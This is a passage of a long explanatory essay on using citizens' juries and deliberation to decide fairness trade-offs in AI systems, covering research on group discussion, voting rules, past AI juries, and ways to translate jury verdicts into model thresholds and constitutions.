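Jurors do much of their work in small groups. A facilitator keeps each group on topic and tries to involve everyone in the discussion without taking a side. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers often plan the seating so that each table has a mix of attitudes and demographic groups. The groups report to the whole jury in plenary sessions, and the jurors then draft their recommendations. Citizen Network's *DIY Democracy*, a guide to running juries, suggests publishing the recommendations with the reasons and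 main evidence for them.

An Australian jury on AI in healthcare followed roughly this pattern in 2023. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jury's 28 members spent 15 days learning online and then met in Sydney for three days. They set their own ground rules, wrote the recommendations in their own words and voted on them in the final session.

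Juries can decide by consensus or by voting, according to a briefing pack from the British government's Innovation in Democracy Programme. An Australian organisation that promotes juries recommends requiring 80% support for a final decision, to discourage members from splitting into two opposing camps. According to newDemocracy's *What is a Citizens' Jury?*, juries rarely need to vote and are often unanimous, and the jury's report can record minority views.

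### What discussion should add to a survey

A survey would be cheaper than a jury and could reach far more people, but it records the opinions people have when they are asked. Few people have ever compared a false positive rate with a false discovery rate, so many would make up their minds on the spot. Deliberation is supposed to bring people closer to the opinions they would hold, given their own values, if they had full information and plenty of time to think.

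People who know less at the start tend to change their opinions more, according to research that Lindell reviews. In the Australian jury, the share of members who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%. This measures confidence rather than knowledge, but a change that large probably reflects some learning.

Discussion can also change what people think they are judging. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project in which participants rated public spaces alone and then discussed them in small groups. Some groups reinterpreted the criteria or noticed different visual details, so their joint judgements were not simply averages of the individual scores. A jury might similarly begin by asking whether a model is accurate and end by asking what happens to the people it flags. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that good arguments have an effect, linking changes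 of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2000) was more pessimistic. He warned that once a group starts to lean one way, its members become reluctant to mention information that points the other way. On a jury about bias, this information might be a member's own experience of being investigated.

### What people think before they deliberate

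Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, surveyed 1,193 US residents. About half read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and the rest about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four descriptions:

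- a "fair" algorithm, which treated people equally whatever their demographic group;
- an "affirmative" algorithm, which favoured members of historically marginalised groups over similar candidates or defendants;
- a "discriminatory" algorithm, which favoured members of historically privileged groups in the same way;
- a control, with no information about how the algorithm treated groups.

Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it. They rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones on all four measures, in both settings. They rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one in hiring, but rated the two equally poorly in bail decisions.

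People of different political views and races agreed about the fair algorithm but not about the affirmative one. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported the affirmative algorithm more. In bail decisions, non-white participants rated it more highly than white participants did. These divisions were small compared with the general agreement. The type of algorithm accounted for roughly 19% of the variation in fairness ratings in hiring and 24% in bail decisions. Its interaction with politics in hiring, or with race in bail, accounted for only about 2%. But a jury may well have to consider something like the affirmative algorithm, for example a higher threshold for the group that a model wrongly flags more often.

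Lima and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who is marginalised. When they asked participants to name such groups, about 82% mentioned racial minorities but only 16% mentioned people on low incomes. Some participants had read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, but this made no detectable difference to their ratings. A short history in a briefing pack is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement. Testimony and discussion might do more, but the experiment did not test them.

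People generally like "fair" algorithms, but this gives a jury less guidance than it seems to. Smart Check did not use nationality and applied the same threshold to everyone, so it would arguably have counted as fair in this survey. Yet the original model was much more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

Another survey looked directly at gaps of this kind. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, a model can have different error rates for them even if it treats everyone by the same rule. Researchers call this the problem of infra-marginality, and Amsterdam's unequal base rates are an example of it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two racial groups. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained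 only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Original difference kept | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred equal accuracy in the final system. When the separate models differed by ten percentage points, participants rated the system that kept the difference highest on average. They also tended to prefer it to the first option, which would have helped Race B without harming anyone, although the statistical evidence for that preference was weaker. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the separate models' results as a natural starting point. Some participants may also have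 doubted that 88% was achievable for both groups, although the question presented this as a fact.

Participants' preferences also depended on how much training data each group had. When the group with the more accurate model also had more data, participants did not clearly favor any option. When that group had less data, they were more inclined to keep the accuracy gap, presumably because they thought cancer was harder to detect in the other group.

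The participants were not typical members of the public. The researchers recruited them through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. Still, other people would plausibly also judge a gap by what they think caused it. This is a good argument for a jury, because jurors can question the stated facts that survey respondents have to accept. Jurors might accept a gap if they took Amsterdam's base rates at face value, but reject it if they learned that investigators had been harsher on one group.

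Discussion does not guarantee a workable answer, however. In *EARN Fairness*, 18 people without AI backgrounds individually chose fairness measures for a credit-rating model, then negotiated in teams to choose or define a measure that reconciled their preferences. Some combinations of measures are mathematically impossible when base rates differ between groups. Someone who understands the model therefore needs to be available while jurors negotiate, so that they do not agree on a combination that cannot be built.

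### Who speaks and who has influence

*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) reports a test of whether people get an equal share of the conversation. The researchers assigned 470 people in two American towns to 94 groups of five, each containing zero to five women. Each group had to choose the most just way to divide the money its members would later earn by correcting spelling errors. Members could agree, for instance, to keep their own earnings, guarantee everyone a minimum, or divide everything equally. Half of the groups decided by majority vote and half had to be unanimous. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track and measured how long they spoke.

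In a group of five, an equal share is 20%. The actual averages for the mixed groups were:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. At these rates, a lone woman would speak for just over three minutes under majority rule, while each of the four men would speak for almost five and a half. Under unanimity she would speak for about four and a half minutes. Karpowitz and colleagues think she would speak more under unanimity because a group that needs everyone's vote expects to hear from everyone, whereas a majority can decide without a lone dissenter.

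After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member. In groups where women were outnumbered, a woman came first or tied for first 13% of the time under majority rule and 25% of the time under unanimity. No lone woman did so under majority rule. In general, people who spoke more received more votes, and the researchers estimate that speaking time explained about 59% of the combined effect of group composition and decision rule on the gap in influence. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, also found that outnumbered women under majority rule received more hostile than supportive interruptions, and then lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. Under unanimity, or when there were many women, supportive interruptions outnumbered hostile ones.

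A unanimity rule strengthens whoever is in the minority, including people who are not disadvantaged. A lone man among four women did almost 29% of the talking under unanimity, compared with 18% under majority rule. An equal share would have been 20%.

The experiment is a limited guide to citizens' juries because the groups had no moderator, all the participants were white, and each combination of rule and gender mix had only six to ten groups. It also did not test what happens to a lone welfare recipient or migrant. If the explanation is that low status and small numbers reinforce each other, the result could be similar or worse. In that case, the usual practice of spreading experience evenly across the tables might be a mistake, because on a jury with two welfare recipients it would leave each of them alone in a group. Seating them together would give each an ally, but the other tables would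 then have to learn about their experience in plenary.

### A more encouraging picture from deliberative polls

The record of deliberative polls is much better. Researchers, including the inventor of the format, analysed 21 of these polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The data covered 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, which gave 2,601 cases of one group discussing one issue. They put each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 before and after the event and looked for three kinds of change:

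- Homogenisation, in which the members' opinions become more alike.
- Polarisation, in which the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination, in which the group's average moves towards the initial average of its more advantaged members, meaning men or people with more education or income.

Suppose the advantaged half of a group starts at 0.8 and the other half at 0.4, for a group average of 0.6. A final average of 0.65 would count as domination, and 0.55 would count as the opposite.

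None of the three changes was both common and large, as all three should have been if social pressure had driven the discussions. Opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but only slightly. Groups polarised in 45% of cases and became more moderate on average. Domination occurred in 45% to 48% of cases, depending on the type of advantage, so groups moved away from their advantaged members slightly more often than towards them. The average individual moved by about a fifth of the scale, so fixed opinions don't explain these results. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other.

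These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that deliberation always lets privileged people impose their views, or always pushes groups to extremes as Sunstein feared. It is less clear how far they contradict the experiment on gender, because Karpowitz and colleagues measured speaking time and perceived influence, whereas the researchers on the polls measured changes of opinion. A woman could speak less than the men in her group without the group's average moving towards the men's opinions, particularly if she and the men had agreed from the start. But speaking less may still matter, because in related research on redistribution, groups in which women had more authority were more generous to the poor.

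The rules of the meetings probably explain much of the remaining difference. Deliberative polls have moderators, balanced briefing materials and varied groups. They do not require a joint decision, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands along the way. Participants give their final opinions in a private questionnaire, so they have little reason to side with an emerging majority. The researchers expect more conformity in formats that aim for a joint decision. Both bodies of work suggest that the design of the process affects whether participants are equal.

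A citizens' jury has facilitators and expert evidence, like a deliberative poll, but it must also agree on a text, like the groups of five, so the poll results should only partly reassure its organisers. The divisions by gender, education and income also split the participants roughly in half, so the averages are little guide to the position of one or two people whose experience nobody else in the room shares.

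Organisers could borrow some of the polls' methods, such as having jurors discuss the likely effects of each option before anyone states a preference, and vote by secret ballot at the end. Facilitators would also need to watch who is speaking. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators often focus on airing a range of views and pay less attention to how speaking time is shared.

### Checking whether the hearing was equal

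Frost and colleagues developed C-JuRI, a tool for assessing the quality of a jury. It turns the OECD's criteria for good deliberation into 77 items, which evaluators check against questionnaires, transcripts and planning documents. The items include questions about the design, such as whether the organisers engaged decision-makers, and about the discussion, such as whether jurors gave reasons, weighed trade-offs and had the chance to write a minority report.

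The researchers tried the tool on their Australian jury and found evidence that it had met 67 items, with room for improvement on 11 of them. It failed three, all about openness. The organisers had not published the names of everyone who influenced the design, told jurors who chose the evidence, or made those people declare conflicts of interest. Another six items were added to the questionnaire too late for these jurors to answer, and one did not apply.

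Most jurors (89%) were satisfied that everyone had an equal opportunity to speak. The other three were not, and six jurors commented that some people had spoken more than others. The researchers suggest that a second facilitator could monitor who is being left out, which seems wise. But they also changed the question for future juries from whether all jurors had "equal opportunities" to express their views to whether there were "opportunities for all jurors" to do so, because people need not all speak for the same length of time. That is true, but a juror who spoke once while others talked for an hour could still agree that there were opportunities for all, so the new question is less likely to detect unequal participation.

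A high average score can hide a bad experience among the jurors whom a system affects. If the three dissatisfied jurors had been the only ones affected, 89% would be a poor result. Evaluators should therefore compare the answers of affected jurors with those of the rest, though this is hard to do anonymously when only two jurors are affected. Evaluators' independence also matters. Three of the four people who assessed the Australian jury had helped to run it, and Frost and colleagues recommend having an independent observer in the room where resources allow.

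Jurors' own ratings can miss serious problems. Abukmail, Dennison and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, compared three English juries on using personal risk to decide who gets cancer screening or a referral. One jury of nine met in person, and juries of eight and seven met online. For the final deliberation, the researchers left the room or switched off their cameras, and each jury chose a member to coordinate the discussion. The researchers then coded the transcripts against six goals, including that jurors express their values, engage with each other's views, use the expert evidence and give reasons.

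The online juries met five of the six goals very well and one somewhat, while the in-person jury met all six only somewhat. One in-person juror repeatedly interrupted the others and shaped much of the discussion, and the coordinator could not regain control. The jury also spent so long arguing about what the first question meant that it rushed the others, and it gave no clear recommendation on one of them. In an online jury, a member noticed that someone had gone quiet and invited them to speak.

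Yet the in-person jurors rated their experience a median of 9 out of 10 and the online jurors a median of 10, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The questionnaires alone would have given little sign that one jury had gone so much worse.

This suggests that leaving jurors without a facilitator is risky, and that evaluators should measure interruptions and speaking time directly, which is fairly easy when each person has a separate microphone. It does not show that online juries are better, because there was only one in-person jury, it had one day while the others had two, and its dominant member might have been just as disruptive on a video call.

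### When 23 jurors outvote two

Equal speaking time would not protect affected people from losing the vote. For example, a jury of 25 might have to decide whether the city may use the hypothetical version of Smart Check discussed earlier, which would flag 25% of Dutch and 42% of non-Dutch applicants who should not be flagged. Two jurors might be non-Dutch residents who have applied for welfare, while the other 23 have never had contact with the benefits system.

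After a careful discussion, the 23 jurors vote to accept the model. They may do so without selfishness or prejudice, because they think the difference in base rates justifies the gap or that the model is better than the existing caseworkers. But the model will never wrongly flag any of them. Amsterdam once projected savings of €2.4 million a year, or about €2.50 per resident, while a wrongly flagged applicant may face a home visit and a late payment. Each juror still has only one vote, however much they stand to lose.

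Different rules would treat the same 23 to 2 vote as follows:

| Rule | Votes needed to approve | Result | Allies the two would need to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13 | Approved | 11 |
| 80% supermajority | 20 | Approved | 4 |
| Majority vote with a minority report | 13 | Approved, with the objection published | 11 |
| Unanimity | 25 | Blocked | None |
| Majority vote with a veto for affected members | 13, and no veto | Blocked | None |

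The supermajority helps the two jurors only if they can persuade at least four others. That is much easier than persuading 11, and it gives the majority a reason to keep listening when the vote looks close. But if everyone else opposes them, the threshold would have to be above 92% for the two to block a decision.

Supermajorities are better at addressing the sampling error that comes with a small jury. Spada and Peixoto discuss them as one way people defend the small size of mini-publics. Suppose the whole city would split evenly on the model if everyone could deliberate. A random jury of 25 would still approve it by a simple majority half the time, but would reach 80% in favour only about 0.2% of the time. An 80% vote is therefore good evidence that the verdict was not an accident of who got a seat. However, the calculation treats the votes as independent, and jurors who have spent days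 together influence each other. It also doesn't show whether the city's majority is treating a minority fairly.

A minority report takes almost no effort and preserves the objection for anyone who later reviews the decision. The two jurors could explain that they would accept the model if a flag led to a phone call about missing documents instead of an investigation. Their explanation might show officials a compromise the jury had overlooked. But the report gives them no power, and officials can ignore it. The jury could strengthen it a little by requiring the majority to answer the objection in writing.

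Unanimity and a veto both give the two minority members real power, and the experiment on gender suggests that they might also get more speaking time if the jury needs their votes. Under unanimity, every other juror can block the proposal too, and 23 people can put a lot of pressure on two. A veto avoids some of this by making clear whose consent the jury needs.

But someone has to decide who counts as affected. Closing the gap could make flags less reliable for Dutch applicants, who might then claim a veto too. If every group could reject any disparity that disadvantaged it, there might be no model that all groups accept. The city would then keep its caseworkers, who were also biased. Two people chosen by lot also have no mandate from the other applicants, some of whom might prefer the model.

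A weaker veto might work better. The two affected jurors could send the proposal back once, with the changes that would make it acceptable to them, and the jury would have to consider those changes before voting again. The other 23 jurors could still approve the original model, but they would have to explain publicly why they rejected the changes.

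## What juries on AI have decided and how a verdict becomes a model setting

A jury that has voted on a bias trade-off still has to tell an engineer what to change. Most juries on AI have ended with principles or conditions, which leave much of that unspecified. Two British juries came closer to specifying a model setting because they had to choose between systems.

### Accuracy or explanation

The two juries, each with 18 members, met for five days in February 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. The organisers asked whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues explain in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that some very accurate systems are so complex that nobody can say how they reached a particular answer, while systems that people can follow may make more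 mistakes.

The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and picked 36 of the 451 applicants to match England's population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. The Jefferson Center, which helped to design and run the juries, lists this as random selection, but only people who noticed an advert could apply. People browsing a job website may also have stronger feelings than most about automated recruitment, which was one of the topics.

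During the first two days, the jurors heard one witness on the trade-off itself, one on the law, one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. They then considered four uses of AI. For each use, they voted anonymously for one of three imaginary systems:

- System A was right in 75% of cases and gave a full explanation.
- System B was right in 85% of cases, about as often as a human expert, and gave a partial explanation. People could know which factors mattered but not how they mattered.
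- System C was right in 95% of cases and gave no explanation.

The organisers chose these figures to make the options clearly different, so they do not describe real products. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use of AI | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
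| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Out of 1,000 decisions, system A would get 250 wrong, system B 150 and system C 50. The 15 jurors who chose A for offenders were therefore willing to accept 200 more mistakes per 1,000 decisions than with C in return for a full explanation, but no juror chose A for strokes.

In the medical cases, jurors thought a fast and correct answer mattered most and an explanation could come later. One juror compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where people only need to know they have won. Outside medicine, jurors thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant improve the next application or an offender work on specific problems. They also saw less need for accuracy in recruitment because there may be no single best candidate.

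Bias came up more in the non-medical cases, where jurors thought the data were more subjective. Many wanted explanations so that people could find the bias and challenge it. Some hoped instead that an automated system would remove the prejudices of individual police officers. Jurors also had some concern about the kidney transplant data, which provide little evidence of how sicker patients would do because patients have to be fairly well to receive a transplant.

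In the case of offenders, the choice of system can depend on how votes are counted. System A had the most votes, though not a majority. If everyone who chose A or C preferred B as a second choice, B would have beaten A by 21 votes to 15 and C by 28 to 8. On that assumption, a police force using head-to-head votes would have chosen B, which was 85% accurate, instead of A, which was 75% accurate.

The two juries heard the same evidence and voted similarly in three of the four cases. But on recruitment, the Manchester jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. A company that had commissioned only the Coventry jury would have received a clear verdict without knowing that a second jury would vote differently.

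### Doubts about the medical votes

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, was one of the bodies that commissioned the juries. Its *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) acknowledges that the emphasis on accuracy may have led jurors to undervalue explanations, and that the organisers arguably left out information about how robust the systems were.

The ICO also thought the wording of the questions may have encouraged jurors to see the systems from the viewpoint of the majority, who receive correct decisions. At later meetings with industry, some participants doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. This is a serious problem for any jury on bias, whose main task is to consider the people who receive wrong decisions.

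Some experts reject the choice between accuracy and explainability, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. Participants in the industry meetings thought cost was a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility. McGrath argues in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the juries' findings could have been different with additional measures and other forms of explanation.

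The choice of witnesses may also explain the contrast between medicine and the other cases. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, jurors heard from people who worked in those fields, but not from job applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference makes the cases harder to compare.

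The difference in votes is so large that some of it would probably remain if the evidence were better. System C won at least 31 of 36 votes in each medical case and no more than nine in the others. But the votes are a poor guide to how often a hospital should forgo explanations, and they don't show which patients the mistakes would affect. A system that is right for 95% of patients could be right for 97% of a group that makes up four-fifths of them and for only 87% of the rest.

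### Conditions instead of settings

The RSA, a British charity that works on social change, held a jury with a broader question in 2018. Over four days between May and October, 25 to 29 people considered when, if ever, it is appropriate to use computer systems to make, or help make, decisions about people. DeepMind, Google's AI company, funded the jury, and a market research company recruited its members. They heard from 24 expert witnesses, according to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*.

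The jurors wanted developers to use unbiased training data, collect no more data than they needed and make it anonymous. They also wanted independent audits and a right to appeal. The RSA reported separately that, for recruitment, they thought an outside body should set and enforce guidelines for employers.

Like the Brussels principles, these conditions can conflict. An auditor cannot check for bias without knowing each person's group, but a developer who collects as little data as possible might not record ethnicity or nationality.

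The RSA's facilitators asked jurors whether they needed a certain level of confidence in a decision before acting on it. Jurors found it hard to name a level, since people do not normally calculate the chance that they are right. They later wanted to know whether the law set a minimum level of accuracy for automated systems, and who decided it. Nobody had asked the jurors to suggest a minimum themselves, though they might have been able to.

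The University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists the questions jurors had to consider, including what to do about "the potential for algorithmic bias and unfair outcomes". Unlike the British juries, this one began with a real lottery, in which the organisers wrote to 6,000 randomly chosen households. They received 109 eligible replies and selected 30 people, 28 of whom took part in the final decisions.

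*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports the jury's 15 recommendations. Each needed the support of at least 24 jurors, and 13 were unanimous. The jurors asked for a national charter, an independent body to manage it, mandatory monitoring, and training data that represent Australia's diversity. One juror objected to the recommendation on training data because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

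The recommendation closest to a model setting was that regulators should approve an AI system only if it performs at least as well as current health care. An engineer can measure this, but the recommendation doesn't specify whether the system must meet the standard for every group or only on average. Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 86% of patients in a majority group and 80% of those in a minority group that makes up a tenth of the population. A new system raises the first figure to 92% and lowers the second to 75%. Overall accuracy rises from about 85% to 90%, so the system passes on average even though it diagnoses the minority less accurately than doctors do. The jurors' repeated concern for under-represented people suggests that they would have rejected this system, but a regulator could still approve it under their wording.

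No jury is known to have set a numerical limit on bias in an AI system, though one may have, since juries publish their reports in many places and languages. The jurors in Coventry and Manchester chose between numbers supplied by the organisers, which measured accuracy rather than bias. The Brussels jury on electricity produced seven principles, and other recent bodies have produced longer lists. An Irish jury of 24 people made 25 recommendations on AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), and an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland made 20 proposals, published in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

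Juries may be able to choose a limit. The juries in Britain, Australia and Brussels were not asked to, and jurors can hardly choose one sensibly without seeing how often a particular system makes mistakes about each group.

### What an engineer needs

If a jury had told Amsterdam that Smart Check must avoid discrimination, the engineers would still have had to decide which error to measure, which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate and what threshold to use. They could have met the demand by equalising either the false positive rate or the false discovery rate, although these measures favoured different groups in Amsterdam.

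Even a verdict with a number in it can be ambiguous. If the jury said that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants must not exceed 10%, it might mean ten percentage points, or it might mean that one group's figure must not be more than 10% higher than the other's. The original model would have fared as follows:

| Measure | Gap in percentage points | Higher figure compared with lower | Within 10 points? | Within 10%? |
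|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 53% higher | No | No |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 19% higher | Yes | No |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 29% higher | Yes | No |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 70% higher | No | No |

The city could have claimed to meet the limit without changing the model, by choosing percentage points and one of the two middle measures.

A usable instruction would be longer. It might say that, over each year, the false positive rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants must be within five percentage points of each other, that the same applies to parents and people without children, and that the system may flag at most 300 of every 1,000 applications. The engineers would then have to check whether any model could satisfy all three requirements.

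Simply asking people for these numbers has not produced agreement. In *EARN Fairness*, no two of the 18 participants set the same limits. Many preferred measures of fairness between individuals. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same result as a member of another group. Only one person chose each of two measures that engineers commonly use to compare groups. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants set strict limits but again did not agree on what those limits should be.

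People can also start from their own ideas of fairness. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 18 participants described in everyday language what they thought was fair in credit rating, then used an interactive prototype to turn their descriptions into criteria that engineers could measure. This could help a jury whose concerns do not fit any standard measure. The jury would still have to agree on one set of criteria, and someone would have to explain the trade-offs involved in meeting them.

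### Choosing from a menu

Choosing between finished options, as jurors did in Coventry and Manchester, may be easier. Engineers would train several models, or try several thresholds on one model, and measure the results for each group. They would then discard any option that is worse than another in at least one respect and better in none. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) builds a set of options this way, comparing each option's performance with its fairness to the people it affects.

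The remaining options depend on what the engineers mean by fairness. Suppose one option gives two groups average outcomes of 70 and 50 on a benefit scale, and another gives both groups 45. Engineers who want to minimise the gap would choose the second, while those who want to help the worse-off group as much as possible would choose the first. *First-See-Then-Design* treats these as separate goals. A jury should see options built for both, because otherwise the engineers will have already made part of its choice.

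Jurors also need to know how each option achieves its results. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of fairness measures, the best available options apply separate thresholds to different groups. In some cases, these options set an upper limit on probability, with or without a lower one, and so select people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones. A welfare model of this kind might flag low-risk applicants and leave out riskier ones from the same group. Jurors might find that rule absurd, even though its fairness figures could look very good.

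Engineers can use the same proof to estimate the best achievable combinations from how risk is distributed within each group, without building a perfect model first. A jury could use this estimate to question a company that says it cannot reduce a gap any further.

Whoever chooses the number and spacing of the options on a menu also has influence. People may favour the middle of three options as a compromise, which could be one reason system B did well in recruitment. Organisers could test this by giving half the jurors a menu with an extra option at one end.

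A jury's choice for one system may also not suit another. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) reports a survey in which people chose between graded options for several uses of AI. One trade-off was between fairness and privacy, which here meant preventing an outsider from working out the make-up of the data behind the system. In a prison scenario, 73% chose options that favoured fairness, as did 67% in a job scenario. For mortgages, 57% favoured privacy, and 32% accepted a strong bias towards one group to get it. The respondents did not deliberate, but their choices varied with the use, as the British juries' votes did.

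### Finding a trade-off rate

When jurors choose from a menu, engineers learn which option they prefer for the current model. If the model changes, engineers need to know how much of one harm jurors would accept to reduce another. *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (2020) proposed a way to measure this. A person rates how important accuracy is compared with each of two fairness measures, and software converts the ratings into weights, then uses the weights to set separate thresholds for younger and older people. The researchers had not yet tested the method with users and expected them to find the ratings difficult. They suggested an alternative in which people repeatedly choose between two options and software works out the weights from their choices.

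Here is how this could work for a welfare model, with invented numbers. The current version has a gap of 18 percentage points between two groups' false positive rates. It misses 250 investigation-worthy cases per 1,000 applications, and some of those will come back to applicants as debts. A facilitator offers one juror a version with a gap of only eight points, but more missed cases:

1. With 290 missed cases, the juror prefers the new version. Closing ten points of the gap is therefore worth more than 40 extra missed cases, or four per point.
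2. With 330 missed cases, the juror prefers the current version, so a point is worth less than eight.
3. With 310, the juror prefers the new version, so a point is worth more than six.
4. With 320, the juror prefers the current version, so a point is worth less than seven.

The juror would therefore accept about 6.5 extra missed cases to reduce the gap by one point. The engineers can now give each available model a total cost, which is its missed cases plus 6.5 times its gap:

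| Model | Gap in points | Missed cases per 1,000 applications | Total cost at 6.5 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 250 | 367 |
| 2 | 12 | 275 | 353 |
| 3 | 6 | 310 | 349 |
| 4 | 2 | 350 | 363 |

Model 3 has the lowest cost. The juror's rate does not have to be exact, because model 3 remains the best choice for any rate between about 5.8 and 10.

Combining the answers of a whole jury is harder. Suppose 23 members of a jury of 25 would accept three extra missed cases per point, while the two members who have been on welfare would accept 50. The median, or middle juror's rate, is three, which leads to model 1, the one with the largest gap. The average is (23 × 3 + 2 × 50)/25, or about 6.8, which leads to model 3. The average reflects how strongly the two feel, but it also lets jurors gain influence by exaggerating. If 24 jurors gave a rate of three, a single juror who claimed a rate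 of 1,000 would raise the average to almost 43 and lead to model 4. So the jury would need to agree on how to combine the rates before anyone sees the answers.

The method assumes that every point of the gap matters equally. Some jurors may care a lot about reducing a gap from 18 points to 8 and very little about closing the last two points. Others may think that no saving can justify a gap above a certain size, and so want a limit rather than a rate. People also give inconsistent answers, so the facilitator should repeat some questions in a different order. The facilitator should also treat the calculated model as a proposal, show the jurors what it does to each group, and let them reject it.

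### Moving the threshold directly

Hsiao, Roth and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, take a simpler approach by reducing the problem to setting risk thresholds. Participants adjust the thresholds in an interactive tool and see how competing measures of fairness change. The team includes Michael Kearns, Duncan Watts and Hamsa Bastani, all at the University of Pennsylvania. The Mack Institute, a research centre there, describes the project as a funded research proposal, and no results appear to have been published yet.

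The tool is attractive for a jury because engineers could enter the chosen threshold without interpreting it, and jurors would see for themselves that the measures conflict rather than take a witness's word for it. But the tool leaves out the choices that Green wanted to bring back in, such as what happens to people after the system flags them.

The project's two aims are to learn which of the best available settings people consider fair and whether the tool's design changes what they consider fair. If people mostly stay near the slider's starting position, for example, the designer would strongly influence the verdict. Until the project has results, a jury could reduce this risk by giving its members different starting positions and checking whether their answers differ.

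### Simulated jurors and public constitutions

Two other methods build people's opinions directly into a model. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated "jurors". It addresses the problem that people often disagree about the examples a model learns from. If seven of ten people rate an online comment harmless, a standard system normally learns that it is harmless, even if the other three belong to the group the comment insults.

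In jury learning, the software learns to predict how each individual rater would judge a new comment. The operator then chooses which groups sit on a jury of, say, 12 people and how many seats each group gets. For every new comment, the software repeatedly draws simulated juries with this composition, predicts the jurors' ratings and combines them into a verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design such juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people in the original dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed the system's decision on 14% of comments. The software also predicted the selected jurors' opinions with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model.

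This is a precise way to turn a decision about representation into a model setting, but it lacks most of what makes a mini-public useful. The raters never hear evidence or talk to one another, so the software reproduces their first impressions. They also don't know which juries they are sitting on. The moderator allocates the seats and could just as easily leave a minority out. A real citizens' jury could allocate them instead, deciding whose judgement should count for which kinds of comment. This method would be less useful for a system like Smart Check, whose training labels came from investigators, because giving some investigators more seats would not bring in the views of applicants.

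The second method produced a set of written principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model judge answers against a list of principles, which the company calls a constitution. In 2023, the team asked about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population by age, gender, income and region, to help write such a list. Participants voted online on proposed principles and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

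The team turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. They compared this model with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic. One test measured whether the models fall back on stereotypes when a question does not give enough information. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories, including age, disability and race. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

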